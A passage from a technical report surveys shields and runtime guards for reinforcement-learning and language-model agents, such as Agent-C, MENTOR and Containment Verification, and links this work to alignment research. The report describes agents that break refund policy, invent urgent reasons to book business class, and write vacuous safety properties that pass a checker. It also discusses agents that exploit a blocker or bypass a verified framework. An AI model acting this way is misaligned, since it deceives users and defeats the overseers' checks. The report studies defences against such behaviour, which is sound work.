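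Klassen and colleagues find such plans by rewriting the problem for an ordinary planning program. After the truck reaches the factory, the program saves a copy of the state. Each animal then tries to reach each of its goals from that copy. The program can skip a goal but incurs a penalty for doing so, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one that blocks the fewest goals.

In five of the 12 test problems, three of them versions of the same problem, ordinary plans blocked at least one goal. Plans found with the new method still blocked one goal, in the truck problem. Changing as few facts as possible was a poor substitute. In one problem it cut the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable. All the methods for avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. They also assume that the other agents act only after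 the first agent has finished, and that the model can represent the damage.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, bring the idea to reinforcement learning. One of the authors is Toro Icarte, who developed reward machines. When the agent finishes, it receives its usual reward multiplied by α₁, plus an extra γ · α₂ · F(s). F(s) estimates how well others can do from the state it leaves behind, and the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weigh its own interests against theirs. There are three versions of F:

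- the expected return of whoever acts next;
- the return of the worst-off possibility;
- the expected return, with no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start.

In a kitchen test, an agent with α₂ = 0 left the fridge open, which spoiled the remaining food, while an agent that considered others closed it. An agent that considered only what it could do itself would also have closed it, but did worse in some tests where the next cook had different abilities.

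In a test in the 2021 version, two agents each needed the only key to a workshop. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second could not finish its task and scored −123. With α₂ between 0.011 and 1, the first agent spent one extra step returning the key, and the scores were −25 and −33. With α₂ above 1, the first agent let the second go first, and the scores were −33 and −25. An α₂ just above 0.011 was therefore enough to give the second agent nearly all the benefit.

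The method needs a probability distribution over what others want, and the paper leaves open where it would come from. The agent may also have an incentive never to finish, because it is penalized for harm only when it finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step gives a negative reward and rewards are not discounted. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the approach to changes in what others know or believe. For example, if a robot puts a screwdriver in a different drawer, the screwdriver is undamaged but nobody else can find it.

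### Side effects that depend on history

Some side effects are harmful only if they happen often. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds through puddles. A passenger may tolerate this occasionally, but not for most of the journey. The car's current state includes its position and speed but not how many puddles it has sped through, so a penalty based on that state cannot capture the passenger's objection.

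In their method, people first label complete journeys as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. A learning algorithm then fits a finite-state controller, a small machine that reads high-level events and predicts the label at the end of the journey. Like a reward machine, it gets those events from a labelling function that the designer supplies. Finally, a planning program combines the controller with the MDP and finds the best policy that keeps side effects below a limit. The user also sets the "slack", the amount of task performance the agent may give up.

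In the driving task, a seven-state controller learned from 300 journeys classified 89% of new ones correctly. The original policy caused a severe side effect on every journey. With a slack of 15%, the new policy caused none in 10,000 simulated journeys. In a second task, an agent had to push a box without dirtying too much of a rug. An eight-state controller learned from 75 examples was 91% accurate. The share of runs with severe side effects fell from 95% to zero with a slack of 20%, but there was no solution at 15%.

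An earlier method failed in both tasks even with a perfect model of the side effects, mainly because it can handle only penalties for single actions. It also divides the slack among all states, which leaves too little in any one state for a precaution that needs a lot of it, such as wrapping the box. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) replaces the tables used in such methods with neural networks, which can handle larger and continuous problems.

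A finite-state controller is also the kind of automaton engineers use to compute shields. They could combine it with an environment model, mark "severe" as a bad outcome, and work backwards from that outcome as usual. The shield would be only as reliable as the controller, which mislabels about one journey in ten.

### What a shield could enforce

An agent with an impact measure can still cause a side effect if the reward is high enough. A designer with a good model could instead turn the measure into a limit. In the box grid, a shield that blocked any action with a relative reachability penalty above 0.2 would forbid the push into the corner but allow the push to the right. However, small losses would add up over many actions, as small risks do under a shield with a per-step limit. The limit would also treat all states as equally valuable, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from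 human feedback which ones matter.

Each way of writing the requirement leaves something for people to supply:

| Requirement | Form | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Do not break the vase | LTL safety property | The harm |
| Keep it possible to store the box | CTL formula | The options worth keeping |
| Break nothing that would have survived without you | Hyperproperty | A baseline and the permitted changes |
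| Do not splash people too often | Learned automaton | Labelled examples |

An agent can get this information by asking the user. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) start from the rule that an agent may change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted. The agent asks about other features when it needs to change them. A shorter list of permissions thus replaces the endless list of things the agent must not disturb, and a shield could enforce "change nothing else" as a safety property over the features in its model.

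People can also give wrong answers. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If its supervisor has confused the switches, any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the robot to the unsafe state. They prove that in such cases no single reward can satisfy the supervisor's expectations in both the supervisor's picture of the world and the real one. The supervisor's expectation, "end up in the safe state", is still correct. This favours asking people for outcomes, which is what a shield's specification contains, and using the model to work out the actions. However, people leave out outcomes they wrongly believe are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

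Feedback can also help after deployment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight of an AUP-style penalty while the agent runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee suits harms that people can tolerate occasionally, such as splashes, better than irreversible ones.

A shield is also limited by the model it is computed from. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace many side effects to models that omit part of the environment, and argue that some omissions are inevitable. If the model has no proposition for puddles, the shield cannot limit how often pedestrians are splashed until someone notices the problem and adds one.

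## Do shields work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent works through a task by calling tools. The model reads the request, writes a call such as `check_distance(origin="Toronto", destination="Chicago")`, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested such agents in a simulated online shop where refunds could go only to the original payment method or to a gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, report that agents booking business trips often tried to get a business-class ticket by inventing an urgent reason; on a live system, the calls in both studies would have spent real money.

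Since 2025, several groups have put a checking program between the model and its tools. Some of these programs have guarantees much like those of the shields in earlier sections. Others are also called shields but have little else in common with those earlier ones.

### What changes when actions are text

The delivery drone had four actions, so a shield could check each one in advance. A tool call consists of a name and arguments, and an argument such as the body of an email can be any text, so no shield could list all the safe emails. If the tool runs code, a single action can be a whole program.

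The state is also harder to define. The water tank's game had 602 states, whereas a language-model agent's state includes its entire conversation and every database its tools can read or change. Designers have to choose a few facts to track, such as whether the customer has logged in.

Something then has to check whether those facts hold. A program can read the amount from a refund call, but deciding whether a message shares private data requires judging its meaning. A designer can approximate that judgement with a text pattern, which always gives the same answer for the same message but will miss a card number written out in words. A second language model can judge the message instead, but then the labels are only as good as that model. The rules usually come from a manual written for people, so someone also has to translate them into logic.

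Shielding is easier in one respect for language-model agents than for physical ones, because refusing a tool call usually leaves the world unchanged, whereas a drone in the wind may crash if it does nothing. A shield can therefore enforce many software safety rules without backward computation, by refusing any call that would break them. Looking ahead matters mainly when the agent has duties to fulfil or when the world changes while it waits.

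### Guards without a safety guarantee

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a family member and asks the user if not. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the language model reconsider. AgentSpec intervenes before an action, after its result comes back, or when the agent finishes. Evaluating the checks takes a few milliseconds.

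In a test with 750 risky coding instructions, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report over 90%, which appears to exclude two categories where the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Human reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

A simulated household robot carried out no hazardous tasks with AgentSpec, compared with up to 79% in some categories without it. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks.

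Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that the language can express the necessary rules, but not how many a designer would think of without those descriptions. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. One generated rule banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine.

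AgentSpec has no safety theorem, and it does not check whether an allowed action will leave the agent with no acceptable next step. A rule that makes the model re-evaluate its action also returns the decision to the model, which the rule was supposed to supervise.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses more techniques from formal methods. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into LTL, and the system groups them into "circuits" according to the actions they concern. When the agent is about to delete data, for example, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules relevant to deletion. Tools, including other models, determine which propositions are true, and a program then checks the formulas.

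However, the final decision is statistical. Each rule has a learned weight, because some of the extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant. ShieldAgent adds up the weights of the rules that would be satisfied if the agent acted, and does the same for not acting. If these sums are s₁ and s₀, the probability it assigns to acting is

P₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₀)),

and the probability of not acting is P₀ = 1 − P₁. It allows the action if P₁ − P₀ is at least ε, a threshold that the user sets.

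ShieldAgent can establish that an action breaks a rule and still allow it. Suppose the threshold ε is −0.2 and doing nothing would satisfy every rule. An action that breaks one rule with a weight of 0.2 has a difference of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so ShieldAgent allows it. If the rule's weight is 2, the difference is 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76, and ShieldAgent blocks the action.

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded runs in six web environments, many of them produced by attacking the agent. It classified about 91% correctly, with false alarms on about 5%. They also had it give a working agent feedback at each step, and measured the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with the policy. This share rose from 23% to 51% on the software platform GitLab and from 68% to 81% on a maps site, with the other four environments in between. ShieldAgent is a useful filter,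 but even with it running, almost half of the completed GitLab tasks broke the policy.

### Predicting violations

Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to intervene earlier. Their system, originally named Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. A Markov chain is like an MDP without a choice of actions. Its states here are combinations of a few facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". ProbGuard normally estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

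(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. The added 1 prevents a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it never occurred in the data. With 30 recorded moves and three possible next states, a move that never occurred gets 1/33, or about 3%.

A model checker then computes the probability that the run will stay safe, and ProbGuard intervenes if this falls below a threshold. The threshold shields described earlier use the lowest risk the agent could still achieve, whereas ProbGuard uses past runs to predict what the agent will probably do. It can therefore interrupt an agent that still has a safe option and was about to take it.

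The household tests show what this costs. ProbGuard either stopped the robot or prompted the language model again with a description of the risk:

| Intervention | Minimum probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
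| Prompt again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the robot prevented most of the useful work along with most of the accidents. Prompting the model again with a warning preserved much more of the work, but it depends on the model following the warning. ProbGuard's version for LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, only adds a warning to the prompt and never overrides an action.

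ProbGuard was also tested in a driving simulator, with driving software that does not use a language model. At one setting, it warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe test drive. At a setting with no false alarms, it warned between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead.

ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, its estimate of the probability of staying safe is close to the true one. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The experiments used 30 runs per task, so the guarantee does not cover them. Even with enough runs, it would guarantee that the prediction is accurate, not that the agent is safe. It also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what happens next.

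### Checking the order of tool calls

Kamath and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. Their system, Agent-C, has a language for rules about the order and content of tool calls, with operators such as Before, After and Forall. One rule for the online shop requires the agent to look up the customer's identity before it opens an order, and the identity must match the order's owner. Agent-C enforces the rules as follows:

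1. The language model writes a tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up any data that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, then checks whether the record could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If it could, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. After a set number of failures, it records an error instead.

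Agent-C can do this while an open-weight model is still generating the call, and can return to the start of the call without reprocessing the whole prompt. Commercial models usually don't provide the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt them again from the beginning.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call passing the check leaves the record compliant, and that every run ending normally satisfies all the rules. The proof holds for any language model and any attempt by a user to manipulate it.

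Agent-C was tested on 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, plus 34 tasks in which a user tries to get the agent to break the rules. Every agent with Agent-C followed the policy in every task. Open-weight models followed it in an average of 38% of tasks without a guard and 82% with the same policy written as AgentSpec rules. Agent-C's perfect score follows from the theorem if the rules translate the policy correctly, so its effect on task completion is more informative. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, it rose from 26% to 53% on the shop tasks. As in the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, restricting the agent often improved its performance.

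Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If an employee transfers an order to a different customer after Agent-C checks a call but before the call runs, the call may go through even though it is no longer allowed.

A subtler limit is that the solver allows an action if at least one compliant continuation exists, even if that continuation depends on a tool giving a favourable answer. Suppose an agent that opens a case must later close it, but may close it only after a supervisor approves. The solver allows the agent to open the case because the supervisor might approve. If the supervisor refuses, the agent can't close the case as required. The theorem still holds, because it covers only runs that end normally and this one would end in an error. A shield computed from a game would not have let the agent open the case, because the environment could prevent the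 agent from closing it.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) compile rules into automata, as shield designers do. Each rule is a contract that separates what the environment must provide from what the agent must then do. For example, a policy service must supply valid refund limits, and the agent must stay within them. This separation distinguishes failures of the service from failures of the agent.

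ContrAgent uses only deterministic tests, such as matching a text pattern or counting calls. Its verdicts are therefore reproducible and much faster than a language model's, though a poorly chosen pattern will produce the same errors every time. Like Agent-C, it blocks a call only if no continuation could satisfy the contract. If the agent keeps putting off something the contract requires, ContrAgent records a violation only when the session ends, which is too late to block anything.

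*SiLR* (2026) instead simulates each proposed tool call one step ahead before allowing it. This catches immediate damage without a full model of the future. But a one-step check would let the agent open the water tank's valve at 94 litres. The computed shield forbids this because the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close again.

### Treating the tools as an opponent

MENTOR is the closest of these systems to a shield in the original sense. It translates a procedural manual into LTL on finite traces and turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. In the manual for business trips, for example, the agent must check the distance before booking and must complete a booking before it finishes. It may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and it may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy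 seat is available.

MENTOR uses the game to compute which calls are unsafe in each situation, either because they break a rule immediately or because they make a later violation unavoidable. It also computes which calls bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties. A solver separately checks the arguments, such as the class of the ticket. MENTOR blocks the call that ends the session while the agent has unfulfilled duties, up to a limit on the number of calls.

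When MENTOR blocks a call, it sends the agent the rule the call would break and a suggested alternative. Agents under guards that only block often repeated the same forbidden call. With an open-weight model, MENTOR can also adjust the probabilities of the next token (piece of text), as *Follow the STARs*, by several of the same researchers, does for a robot's actions. MENTOR rules out tokens that can lead only to forbidden tool names and favours those that continue a useful call. Because it adjusts each argument separately, a forbidden combination of arguments can still appear, so it also checks the finished call.

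The tests measured the share of tasks in which an agent succeeded in all five of five attempts. These are results with and without the version of MENTOR that gives advice in text:

| Agent | Tasks | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Operations | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 23% | 26% |
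| Llama 3.1 | Banking | 0% | 76% |

The gains are large in most cases, but the results are well short of perfect. The game is exact only relative to its formulas and labels, and language models supply both. To translate the manuals, one copy of Claude Opus 5 wrote the formulas, and another wrote example runs and marked them as compliant or not. The two revised their work until they agreed or reached a limit. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement is evidence, not proof, that the formulas match the manual. Compliance dropped when weaker models did the translation.

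While the agent runs, another language model labels the user's request and any tool results written in ordinary language. If that model were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, a task with 50 labels would have about a 40% chance of at least one mistake. The arrangement does stop the agent from inventing an urgent reason for the trip later. Before the agent makes its first call, the labelling model reads the user's request and records whether the trip is urgent.

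MENTOR controls only tool calls. It cannot stop an agent from telling a customer something false or confidential in an ordinary reply.

### Proving the software around the model

Agent-C's theorem covers an algorithm, so a bug in its implementation could still let a forbidden call through. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) addresses this gap by verifying the framework, the ordinary software that receives the model's chosen actions and carries them out. The proof treats the language model as a procedure that may return any value of the type "Action", and therefore covers every sequence of actions that any model could choose, however capable or hostile.

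The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. An abstract one sets out which events, such as reading a file, may cross the boundary to the outside world. A concrete one describes how the framework operates. Moon and Varshney prove that:

- the two descriptions start in matching states;
- for every step of the concrete description, the abstract one has a matching step with the same action;
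- whenever the abstract step obeys the safety policy, so does the concrete one.

They also proved that the abstract description obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. It follows, step by step, that the concrete description does too. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and used Dafny to compile the verified code into Python.

The method was applied to PocketFlow, a very small framework for language-model agents, using an interface with four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. These properties are easy to preserve because the framework can always refuse an action.

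The main assumption is that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified framework. An agent that could open its own network connection, or exploit a flaw in the operating system, would bypass it. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which isolates the whole program from the rest of the computer. They also rely on the Dafny tools to be correct, and on a small unverified component that converts the model's output into an action.

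Even if those assumptions hold, the guarantee is only as strong as the policy and the list of actions. If an approved tool can run any shell command, the proof shows only that the agent used an approved tool. The same is true of an approved email tool if the policy doesn't restrict what the agent may send. Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness because these properties depend on what the model's words mean.

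Writing specifications and proofs by hand is slow, which the 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" had identified as an obstacle. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write them instead. They hid the framework's code from the model while it wrote the safety property, so that it could not just describe what the code already did. When they let the model see the code in one comparison, a safety property referred to a field that the model had left empty, which made the property true but meaningless. The result still passed the proof checker and three separate quality tests. Someone therefore still needs to read the specification, even when a machine has checked the proof.

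### Guarding an agent that is still learning

The original shields protected agents during training, when agents try the most dangerous things. The experiments with AgentSpec, ShieldAgent, Agent-C and MENTOR all used already trained language models, so they did not test what would happen if developers used reinforcement learning to train a model behind one of these guards.

The *Road Runner* agent eventually found a situation that its Blocker misjudged. A language model in training could similarly find wording that a labelling model misreads, if doing so led to more reward. Deterministic checks on a narrow set of actions would give the language model less to exploit. This is a reason to prefer designs like Agent-C and Containment Verification for rules that such checks can express. They cannot yet express "Do not share private data", except crudely as a text pattern.

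## How much have the two fields used each other's work?

In the summer of 2017, two groups proposed putting a filter between a learning agent and its environment. In July, Saunders and colleagues released *Trial without Error*, in which a person, and later a neural network, blocks the agent's catastrophic actions. In August, Alshiekh and colleagues released *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, in which a program computed from a formal specification does the blocking. Neither group cited the other, which means little because the papers came out so close together. But neither group cited older work from the other's field either, although it was available.

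### Two filters in one summer

The 29 references in *Trial without Error* include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a paper on learning from human preferences, but nothing from formal methods. *Shield Synthesis* had appeared two years earlier, and Ramadge and Wonham's theory of supervisors that disable events had appeared thirty years earlier.

Alshiekh and colleagues list 24 works, about half from formal methods and control theory and none from alignment research. They cite neither *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nor Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents. They do cite two papers on safe exploration, but these came from mainstream machine learning and robotics.

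The two lists share three entries: a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning by García and Fernández, DeepMind's paper on learning to play Atari games, and the software that runs those games. The overlap is in the machine learning that both fields build on.

The two designs overlap more than the literature they draw on. Both filters work with any learning algorithm, and both groups present this as an advantage. Both let the agent suggest an alternative to a blocked action. In one version of the Blocker, the agent keeps choosing until the Blocker allows an action, while Alshiekh and colleagues have the agent submit a ranked list. Saunders and colleagues noticed that blocking in effect changes a game's transition function, and considered whether this might make the game harder to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues turned the same observation into a proof by treating the shield and the environment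 as a single MDP.

Each group also described a difficulty as unavoidable when the other had partly overcome it. Saunders and colleagues wrote that for model-free agents, which learn without a model of the environment, human intervention was the only current way to prevent every catastrophe. In a footnote, they dismissed hand-coded safeguards on the grounds that accidents in complex domains are too diverse. But Alshiekh and colleagues guarded model-free agents with a shield that had a model of the environment, even though the agents had none. This is enough wherever someone can write down a sound abstraction of the environment.

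Alshiekh and colleagues called the need for such a model the main downside of their method. They compared a shield to a teacher who intervenes only when absolutely necessary, and cited earlier research on human teachers. Experiments with the Blocker, which learned from labelled examples and used no model, showed what such a teacher can do and how it fails.

### Four reference lists

Two later works were more likely to draw on both fields. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal guarantees as a general approach to AI safety, and its 17 authors include researchers from both fields. Könighofer and colleagues wrote their 2025 overview of shielding for computer scientists in general, so they had reason to cite work from outside their specialty. The table compares the reference lists of these two works with those of the 2017 pair.

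| Work | Starting point | Entries | What it cites from the other field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, 2017 | Alignment | 29 | Nothing from formal methods |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017 | Shielding | 24 | Nothing from alignment research |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Both fields | More than 200 | Many works from formal methods, but none on shielding by name |
| Könighofer and colleagues, 2025 | Shielding | 40 | One work, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* |

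The only link between the two later works is a single citation. Könighofer and colleagues cite *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to support the statement that reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantees, but they do not discuss its framework.

On the alignment side, Dalrymple and colleagues cite work close to shielding. One example is a 2016 paper by Junges and colleagues on safety-constrained reinforcement learning, which Alshiekh and colleagues had discussed as one of the methods most similar to their own. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite textbooks on model checking and research on verified controllers. The absence of shields is surprising because their framework describes something very similar.

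Four reference lists cannot show how often the fields cite each other. They show that there was some contact, and they are consistent with there having been little, but also with many other histories. The papers were not chosen at random: the two from 2017 were included because they resemble each other, and the two later ones because contact seemed likely. Reference lists also leave out conversations, and a single citation may be only a courtesy.

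A proper test would count citations in both directions among all papers on shielding, safe exploration and side effects in a fixed set of conferences and journals. It would also need a comparison, such as how often each group cites constrained reinforcement learning. Most specialties rarely cite their neighbours, so a low count would be remarkable only if it were lower than usual.

### Researchers in both fields

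This report has already mentioned some exceptions to the limited exchange between the two fields. De Giacomo and colleagues cited papers on both alignment and shielding in their work on restraining bolts, and Toro Icarte and Klassen worked on reward machines and later on side effects.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who both co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also connect the fields. Skalse co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a well-known alignment paper about systems that acquire goals their designers did not intend. Abate works on formal verification and on reinforcement learning from logical specifications. Together they wrote the paper on the limits of Markov rewards that an earlier section used to compare rewards with formulas.

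Goodall and colleagues, of Imperial College London, connect the two fields in their conference tutorial of May 2026. Its second slide lists open problems in AI, including alignment, and cites a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on the catastrophic risks of superintelligent agents. However, the slide puts safe exploration and reward hacking under "safety" and lists alignment separately, defining it as agreement with human preferences and social norms. Amodei and colleagues had treated all of these as one family of accidents. Goodall and colleagues also ask what guarantees are possible in a truly unknown environment, a question that Kosoy, as well as Cohen and colleagues, had studied as alignment theorists.

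In most of these cases the fields met over rewards and specifications. Direct exchange about shields is harder to find.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its resemblance to a shield

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They also mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures. Dalrymple and colleagues want a similar basis for AI systems, with a quantitative guarantee that rests on stated assumptions.

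Their framework has three parts, and each has a counterpart in a shield. The last column uses the water tank from the 2017 paper.

| Part | What it does | Counterpart in a shield | Water tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next | Environment model | An open valve changes the level by 0 to +2 litres per second, a closed one by −1 to 0 |
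| Safety specification | Assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of policy and world model | Temporal-logic formula, sometimes with a limit on risk | Never overflow, run dry or switch the valve too soon |
| Verifier | Computes or estimates that number | Backward computation or probabilistic model checking | The valve may open at up to 93 litres and close from 4 |

A guaranteed safe system consists of a policy π, a world model m, a specification ψ and a verifier V. The verifier's result V(π, m) must be in a range that people have declared acceptable.

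The world model returns sets of distributions, so it covers several kinds of shield. If every set contains a single distribution, the model is an ordinary MDP. If the sets contain ranges of probabilities, it is a robust MDP. If they contain every distribution over the possible next states, the next state can always be the worst possible one, as in the game used to construct an absolute shield. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. Alshiekh and colleagues apply the same rule to abstractions.

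The match is not exact, because the formal definition has the verifier judge a whole policy, whereas a shield judges one action at a time and can guard a policy that would be unsafe by itself. The difference disappears if the agent and its shield together count as the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for checks before and during deployment, and describe an arrangement in which the verifier must approve every output before it reaches the world.

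When a verifier rejects an output, the system still needs something to do. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe, and recommend a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. Shielding research has worked out an answer to this problem. An absolute shield with a correct model keeps the agent in the winning region, where a safe action is always available.

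The definition also has no equivalent of minimal interference, so a drone that never takes off could satisfy it. According to a footnote in the paper, "safety" there means any important requirement, not safety in the formal sense of Alpern and Schneider.

### How the framework rates different methods

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to each part by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked. The levels run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications, and 0 to 10 for verifiers.

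By these definitions, the water tank's formulas are a level 3 specification, because engineers wrote them by hand for a few limited properties. MENTOR's rules for language-model agents resemble level 4, where the specification is written in logic but a neural network determines what some of its terms mean. A level 7 specification would fully describe everything people might want in every context. The water tank's verifier is at about level 9, which requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure and includes proofs that the probability is zero.

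A shield thus offers strong proof of a modest specification. The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* are much more ambitious, from household robots to stabilising the climate. In one of the narrower examples, a program would check each sequence requested from a DNA synthesis machine against a model that links molecular structure to disease, and the machine would refuse any sequence whose risk exceeded a cautious limit. This is close to a post-shield that makes a single decision, with refusal as its replacement action, although modelling the biology would be the difficult part.

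### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. The most basic is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

They first reply that a guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is useful if someone can estimate ε, but an estimate would leave out the errors that matter most, which are those nobody has anticipated, such as the crane missing from the drone's map.

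Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This seems only partly right. A dangerous system can use a model that is hidden inside a neural network and only good enough for its own plans, but a verifier needs one that covers every relevant danger, that people can inspect, and that is small enough to compute with. Könighofer and colleagues already list the size of realistic models among the main problems for shields.

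The third reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them. Könighofer and colleagues did this for the second drone in their demonstration. But this requirement makes an agent more cautious, and a car that has to be safe even if every pedestrian might jump in front of it could hardly drive down a busy street.

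The next objection is that "harm" is too vague to specify directly, and a measurable substitute that tracks it well in ordinary life may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that nearly every approach to AI safety has to formalise its goals, so the difficulty is not specific to theirs. They add that AI systems can help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them conflict. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, nobody can fully define what counts as a camera correctly recognising a pedestrian, but a car can be required not to hit anyone.

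They also sketch a formal definition of harm. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and a default utility represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome has a utility below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome. If the default is 0.8 and breaking the vase has a utility of 0.5, the cleaning robot has caused harm by breaking it, provided that another route would have spared the vase.

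This definition has the same weakness as an impact measure, because the result depends on what the outcome is compared with. If the vase was about to fall off a conveyor belt anyway, someone has to decide whether the default is an intact vase or a broken one. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and acknowledge that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model. They do not connect it with Krakovna and colleagues' experiments on baselines, which had explored this choice in detail.

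Another objection is that formal proofs take too much skilled labour, to which the reply is that AI can do most of it. A proof is much easier to check than to find, and a checker needs only a few hundred lines of trusted code, so people do not have to understand the proof or the system that found it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a proof-finding system only on mathematics and computer science, and allowing it only to add facts to a formal library, so that it would have little opportunity to do harm.

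Later research supports this reply. Moon and Varshney had Claude models do this work two years later, though people still need to read the specifications.

Developers are tempted to skip expensive safety measures. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of theirs to fall, because developers could reuse a good specification and verification tool for each new system, whereas they must repeat thorough testing every time. This argument is strongest when the environment stays the same, because a new setting needs a new world model, and building that model is usually a large part of the work of making a shield.

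### Bounding harm when the model is uncertain

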